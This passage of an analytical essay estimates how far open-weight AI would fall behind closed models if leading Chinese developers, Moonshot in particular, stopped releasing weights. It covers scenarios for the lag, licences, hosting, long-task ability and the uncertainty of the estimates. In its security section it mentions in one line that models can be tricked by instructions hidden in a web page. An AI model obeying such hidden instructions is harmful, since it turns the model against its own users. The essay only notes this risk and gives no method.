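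Chinese developers would then put more effort into models with fewer than 2 trillion weights. If these can match much larger ones, as Z.ai says its GLM-5.4 does, p stays near 1 and the lag settles at about six months. If the size limit slows these developers by a quarter and nobody else speeds up, the lag grows by another 0.25 × 12 = 3 months in a year, to about nine months. Amazon and other foreign developers could prevent that, since the limits don't apply to them.

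### All leading Chinese developers stop

On December's scores, losing every Chinese developer would at first lower the level of open-weight AI no more than losing Moonshot alone, because Ergo, which is not Chinese, scores about the same as Hy4, the next-best Chinese model after Moonshot's. This has been true only since Ergo came out. In November, Chinese models held all twelve leading places on the Progress Index, so the best open-weight model from anywhere else must have been at least 23 points behind K3.1 Pro.

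The later effects would be much worse than those of a single exit. If American developers and Mistral together released a leading model every three months, each 175 days behind the closed frontier, the average lag would be about seven months (175 days plus 45, half the interval between releases). But these developers have relied on Chinese work, such as DeepSeek's technical reports and the Kimi outputs that helped to train Inkling. If losing that work slowed them to half the pace of the closed frontier, the lag would grow by six months in a year, to about 13 months.

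The replacement would also depend heavily on one company, Amazon. In Amazon's comparison on scientific research tasks, its Ergo model scored 21.3%, compared with 3.1% for Mistral Large 4, 2.9% for Inkling 2 Small and 1.0% for Muse Spark Open. Amazon chose and ran most of these tests itself, so the results call for some caution. But EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Ergo led Inkling 2 Small by only four points on the Agent Arena Index, which ranks models on agent tasks, and that Inkling was better at general chat.

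### What an exit leaves intact

People who already have the weights could keep running them, so a company with a product built on K3.1 Pro would not be affected immediately. They could also train the models further, as Moonshot did with K3's base. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which used far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. By Raschka's dates, K3 matched the closed frontier of April 23 and K3.1 Pro matched that of September 1. Moonshot therefore gained 131 days of closed progress between models launched 99 days apart, without training a new base.

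An outside company could try the same with K3.1 Pro, but it would lack Moonshot's practice tasks, its training software and probably its experience. It would also need enough chips to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights, which Amazon or Nvidia could afford but most universities couldn't. Further training by outsiders would therefore probably slow the growth of the lag for one generation, then slow it less as the base model became outdated.

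Hosting companies could also keep selling access, and should find plenty of customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. Running an old model also gets cheaper as chips and software improve. Mozilla found that the price of GPT-4-level AI fell about 60-fold in 45 months, though much of that fall came from newer, smaller models, which would become scarcer if the leading developers stopped releasing weights.

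Once a developer stops releasing weights, the licences on its existing models matter more. V4.1 Flash has an MIT licence, so anyone may host it whatever DeepSeek does later. A large company that wants to start hosting Kimi K3 needs an agreement with Moonshot, but Moonshot could refuse or either government could forbid the deal. Without new agreements, only small hosts and those with existing agreements could sell access, and big customers would have to run K3 themselves.

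### What fades

A model has no information about events after its training data ends. Users can partly make up for this by giving it a search engine or current documents, which works well for news and prices. It works less well for a programming tool that has changed throughout, because the model will keep using the old version it learned.

Security would get worse in two ways. A developer that stopped releasing weights would not publish a safer version, so if someone found a new way to trick the model, such as hiding instructions in a web page, its users would have to fix the problem themselves. Defenders who can use only open weights would also fall further behind attackers with access to closed models. In October 2026, Epoch AI measured open models' lag in cyber capabilities at six or seven months, and a year without better open models would increase it to 18 or 19. Attackers who depend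 on open weights would fall behind too, which is the main benefit of an exit for everyone else.

Open models would lose competitiveness fastest on long tasks. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months and that open models are 4.4 months behind, which means that closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). If the lag were 15 months, they could complete tasks about 6.6 times as long. A company with an open model that can do a day's programming would then be competing with companies whose models can do more than a working week's.

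A single generation can make a large difference. On Amazon's private software-engineering test, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 40.8 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. A company that had kept a model as good as Opus 4.8 would still have a useful assistant, but few customers would pay for it if they could buy Opus 5.5.

### What others have forecast

There doesn't seem to be a published forecast that puts a lag on a joint exit. Most numerical forecasts extend a trend and so assume that developers keep publishing. Jamie Dborin's failed forecast for December 2026 was of this kind. Mozilla's figures would also imply a meeting point if the trends lasted. It finds that open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months, faster than the closed models' 5.5, so:

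months until open models catch up = log₂(1.74) ÷ (1 ÷ 3.9 − 1 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 11

That would be in summer 2027. Mozilla doesn't predict this itself, and it stresses that the gap resets with each round of releases.

Other forecasts change one assumption at a time. The people who told Reuters that Moonshot's major releases might come a year apart assumed that it would lose its overseas computing but keep publishing. Interconnects expects fewer models near the frontier because of rising costs, whatever governments do. ChinaTalk's scenarios depend on how much Beijing permits. Epoch AI's newsletter *Keeping up with the GPTs* asked in April 2026 whether Chinese and open developers can keep up through distillation and talent. That question concerns their ability to train good models rather than their willingness to release them. These causes could add up. If Moonshot were short of chips and also published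 a generation late, it would fall much further behind than either forecast suggests.

### How wrong the estimates could be

The starting lag depends on which tests are used, and that choice could make a bigger difference than some of the scenarios do. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. If the private tests are a better guide, most of the lags in the table are several months too short. The models' ranking is also uncertain. On Amazon's private software-engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4 and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 58.6, so by that measure the open frontier would lose nothing if Moonshot stopped releasing weights.

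Converting points into months by simple division is also imprecise. Epoch AI's averages imply that closed models gain 2 points a month. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 eight and a half months after GPT-5, and it scored 8 points higher, a gain of only about 1 point a month. A loss of 3 points could therefore mean one and a half months or three. The scenarios avoid some of this error by using the dates on which closed models reached each score.

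A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability, because closed models improve in jumps. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) pointed out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier but already trailed Claude Fable 5 by 9 points.

Open-weight AI might decline less than expected, mainly because good replacements already exist as closed models. If every Chinese developer stopped releasing weights, Meta could release the weights of Muse Wonder within weeks, and it would probably become the best open-weight model. If only Moonshot stopped, Alibaba could do the same with Qwen4-Max, though it might not quite match K3.1 Pro.

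If the leading Chinese developers all stopped releasing weights, Meta would have stronger reasons both to keep Muse Wonder closed and to open it. With fewer good free models available, customers would pay more for Muse Wonder, which would strengthen the commercial case for keeping it closed. The political case for opening it would also be stronger, because Meta could then offer the world's best open-weight model and an American one. Meta has weighed these commercial and political reasons differently at different times, so it is unclear whether it would release the weights.
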